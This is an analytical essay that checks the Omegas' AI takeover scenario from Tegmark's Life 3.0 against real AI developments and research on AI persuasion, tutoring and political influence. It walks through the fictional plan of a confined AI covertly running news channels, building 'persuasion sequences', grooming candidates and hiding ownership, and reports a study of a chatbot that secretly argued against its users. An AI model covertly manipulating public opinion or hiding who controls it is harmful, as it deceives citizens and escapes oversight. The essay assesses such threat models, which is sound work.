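To keep Prometheus confined, the Omegas sell neither access to it nor the complicated software it writes. Real AI companies, by contrast, sell access to their models. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers, to programmers building it into their products, and through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. In the story, Amazon unknowingly rents servers to an AI that earns money on Amazon's own marketplace for online tasks. Amazon closed that marketplace in 2026, the same year it sold access to GPT-6 Astra.

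Tegmark gives the Omegas a commercial reason as well as a safety reason for keeping their AI to themselves. In a passage on the stock market, which Thompson reprints and the Nautilus excerpt cuts, he argues that anyone with the first superintelligent AI is better off investing in their own companies than in other people's. The same reasoning applies to selling access, which would let customers keep some of the profit. But this reasoning holds only for a company that is far ahead. A company whose rivals are only months behind can't take over one industry after another before they catch up. It earns more by selling to all of them at once, and its customers will find uses for the AI that its own staff would never have thought of. Hanson's objection to UberTool, that useful tools need a large community of users to improve them, also supports selling access.

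The labs therefore look more like the company that employs the Omegas and funds their research until the launch than like the Omegas themselves. The MTurk money makes the Omegas independent. It pays for the first film, and the media company then pays for data centres and laboratories, so no outside investor ever has a reason to ask what they are doing.

The Omegas' $100 million a day is $36.5 billion a year, and they still keep their businesses private, claiming that shareholders would object to spending so much on community projects. Anthropic, by contrast, sold shares to the public in 2026, after telling investors about a possible acceleration in its research. Selling shares publicly makes it much harder for a company to keep the existence of a powerful AI secret, even if it can still hide how the AI works.

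### New inventions

After the films, companies that the Omegas secretly own begin to sell inventions. One is a battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery in half the mass and charges in under a minute. Others are a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as its best competitor, a wire that superconducts at room temperature, and a range of robots. Two companies announce Phase II trials, which test a drug on a limited number of patients. One trial is for a weight-loss drug without side effects, and the other is for a cancer drug.

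Prometheus doesn't build these things itself. Thompson compared its disguised research reports with the technical paper on GPT-4, which credits the model with help on formatting, summaries and copy-editing. That parallel was very weak in 2023, but three years later OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is far closer to what Prometheus does for the Omegas' scientists. AI also contributes to computing. The same issue of Clark's newsletter covers Fable's ability to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. This matches the first half of the story's hardware step, in which Prometheus gets as much as it can out of existing machines before it designs better ones.

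Mathematics and software are the easiest places for such an AI to start, because people or computers can check a proof or a program without building anything. Research on batteries and drugs normally takes years of trial and error, as Tegmark acknowledges. He gets around this by assuming that Prometheus already knows which steps will work, so that progress depends only on how fast people can learn and build. That is a bigger assumption than any he makes about films. Even a perfect design would need some changes to existing infrastructure. If an ordinary laptop battery holds 50 watt-hours, the Omegas' version holds 100, and charging it in a minute takes 6 kilowatts, about twice what a British wall socket can supply.

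A reader could easily give the story too much credit for its weight-loss drug. Effective drugs of this kind did arrive after 2017, notably semaglutide, which American regulators approved for weight loss in 2021. But semaglutide came out of conventional pharmaceutical research and often causes nausea, and a well-known company sells it under the company's own name.

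## From news channels to political power

Within a year of their first film, the Omegas add free, ad-free news channels. They use film profits to hire well-known reporters and reward anyone who sends in a story. Prometheus finds many of the scoops itself by monitoring the internet, but the channels credit them to members of the public. This monitoring implies that the Omegas now feed live data to a machine they once kept offline. In divided countries, the Omegas run a channel for each political camp, and these channels appear to have different owners. Where possible, the Omegas buy the channels people already watch. They also comply with government censorship of the news.

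The persuasion starts about a year later, with causes that few people would object to, such as avoiding nuclear war. Prometheus can already design a course to suit any learner, and it uses the same skill to make "persuasion sequences". Each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch another, which shifts it further. To calm a conflict between two countries, for example, the Omegas release documentaries in both countries that give a more balanced history of the conflict. News reports then explain who on the viewer's own side profits from it, and likeable characters from the other country appear in popular shows.

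Support grows for the seven slogans. Five of them, from tax cuts to open borders, weaken governments. Democracy gives the Omegas more influence over who governs, and "socially responsible companies" take over the services that governments give up. Prometheus chooses which candidates to groom. Finally, the Humanitarian Alliance employs people on its projects, and many become more loyal to it than to their own government.

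The plan works only if Prometheus is very good at changing minds, people watch and trust its channels, the Omegas hide who is behind them, and their opponents fail to organise. Evidence on the first condition is little help in judging the other three.

### Changing minds in conversation

AI has probably met the first requirement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

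The AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

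In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional canvassers achieved. About four and a half months later, talking to the AI or a canvasser had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The Omegas, however, persuade by video, which can't answer a viewer's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports that a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. Some of that advantage would therefore probably disappear on television. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two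 survey experiments with 19,145 people, but the Omegas would need AI that makes better advertisements.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single persuasive film would therefore do the Omegas little lasting good, but they broadcast every day and could keep renewing the effect.

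### Getting people to listen

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 support this view. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign sent voters texts from an AI chatbot and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every million voters texted, that would be 1,700 to 3,400 people, and even if the chatbot won over a fifth of them, the campaign would gain at most 680 votes. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes campaigns using such texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so the low response isn't purely a failure of persuasion.

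Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who spent about 90% of that, lost badly. They also did worse in key races than the polls had predicted, whereas effective AI persuasion late in the campaign should have helped them beat the polls. But they might have lost by more without the advertisements, and using AI to make an advertisement doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive.

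The Omegas spend years building an audience with films and trustworthy news before they start persuading anyone. Tegmark was right to put this first, because real campaigns lack attention. The Omegas can also wait. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. If the Omegas spent a year's media revenue, $36.5 billion, on politics, they could persuade 365 million voters at $100 each or 487 million at $75. Costs would rise long before they reached such numbers, but their money still seems to matter more than Prometheus's skill.

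No AI company has built a news network like the Omegas'. A more likely channel for political influence is the chatbot, which hundreds of millions of people use every week, sometimes to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the most persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

### Hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

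Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion on the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations). The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

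This counts against the story, but the two groups differed in more than secrecy. The hidden persuader had to wait for its subject to come up, so it may have made far fewer arguments. A news channel can choose its subjects and return to them every night.

The effect of several years of this is hard to predict. If every eight weeks added a point and nothing faded, opinion would move 13 points in two years, enough for a landslide in an evenly divided country. If each point soon faded to 14% of its size, the share that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the total would be about 2.7 points. That could decide a close election, but it wouldn't produce landslides in one country after another.

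Neither experiment can show which figure is closer. The participants hadn't relied on the persuader for years, and they could still get other views from their usual news and friends. In the story, the Omegas may also own the rival channel, and the viewer's friends watch similar programmes. This could make persuasion much stronger, but a short trial with a few thousand separate volunteers can't measure that effect.

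The Omegas may not need to hide that an AI makes their programmes. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. Hiding who owns the channels matters more, since viewers who learned that both sides' news came from one company would have good reason to distrust it.

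Real attempts at hidden influence have not done well. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models covered five campaigns. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and several faked replies to their own posts. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of false accounts arguing that the chip-maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. However, these are the operations that investigators caught, and one that worked as well as the Omegas' would probably have gone undetected.

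### Courses for everyone

The Omegas sell or give away courses on almost every subject, from basic reading to cancer research. Thompson compares them with Khan Academy, an educational non-profit that began using GPT-4 for personalised teaching in March 2023. Khan Academy's tutor does the same job as Prometheus's courses, but two randomised trials of AI tutoring reported in 2026 had very different results on how well it works.

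The better result came from Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's Gemini tutor in mathematics lessons for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations among 1,763 students, which would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this with more than a year of typical progress. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026), gives a p-value of 0.029, so a gain this large would be unlikely if the tutor had no effect. But the trial covered only 48 classrooms, and Google was testing its own product.

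Khan Academy's AI tutor did less well in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and often just clicked on a suggested question.

The two results are compatible because the trials tested different tutors on different students. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies of cause and effect, up from 20 in March, and still advises against applying the findings to American schools in general. But the Tennessee result bears directly on the Omegas' plan, because their courses leave people "craving to learn more" and their persuasion sequences rely on that craving, while the Tennessee students mostly ignored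 a free tutor that was one click away. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, a teacher was in the room and had planned the lesson around the AI.

### Opponents, money and loyalty

The Omegas' opponents are rich and numerous, but they never unite. The Omegas adopt the right's slogans. The left dislikes the free trade and the cuts in government services, but welcomes the fall in poverty and military spending. Old industries compete for government bailouts.

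Real AI companies have met effective opposition to their data centres. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The Omegas avoid this kind of trouble by running their data centres largely on solar power, and their companies pay for local projects and donate to local politicians. The votes show that people will resist when the costs are local and easy to see, but not that they would resist a popular news channel or a free school.

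AI companies also try to influence politics in more conventional ways than the Omegas. Anthropic circulated a draft AI law in Congress in 2026, and after Politico published the confidential text in October, safety advocates attacked it as too weak. The company then promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group on the other side of that dispute. This funding is the nearest real equivalent to grooming candidates, but the donors are publicly known, oppose one another, and are fighting over AI law rather than anything like the seven slogans. Since 2017, many governments have moved away from the Omegas' programme on trade and defence by raising tariffs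 and military budgets.

The Omegas win most of their votes by making people better off. Tegmark's "simple mathematical explanation" is that the poorest half of the world earned only about 4% of global income, so the companies could win them over with a modest share of their profits. The world economy was roughly $80 trillion in 2017, so 4% was about $3.2 trillion. Raising these incomes by a tenth would cost $320 billion a year, almost nine times the media company's rate of revenue after three months. The share is modest only if the Omegas already own much of the world's industry, so this step depends on the inventions and robots that come before it.

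Thompson suggests comparing this corporate welfare with Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies and privately owned land at 2.5% of their value each year and share the proceeds among all adult citizens. Both schemes spread the wealth from AI widely, but they have opposite effects on government. Altman's scheme needs a state strong enough to tax the richest companies, and people would receive the money as citizens. In the story, the movement for a tax-funded basic income collapses because the Omegas' companies already provide much the same thing, and people are grateful to the companies for it.

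### Could anyone notice in time?

Johnson finds a subtle economic path to power both in Tegmark's story and in the opening of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He compares it to move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move puzzled expert commentators before its purpose became clear. On this reading, people can't foresee a takeover because they can't tell how any one activity serves the larger plan.

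Stated this generally, the claim is almost impossible to check before it is too late. If AI companies do nothing suspicious for ten years, that fits a harmless future and a well-hidden plan equally well. A game of Go has a clear winner after a few hours, but waiting to see whether a takeover happens defeats the purpose of warning about it.

Tegmark's version is easier to check because its steps are specific and most of them leave traces. In the story, people speculate about a secret AI within months of the first film, commentators notice support growing for the same seven slogans, and investment firms find that their trading algorithms have stopped working, but nobody connects these things. Tax authorities and journalists already know how to look for news channels that lose money year after year without an obvious backer, and for apparent rivals that have the same owner. They could do so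 well before the first landslide.
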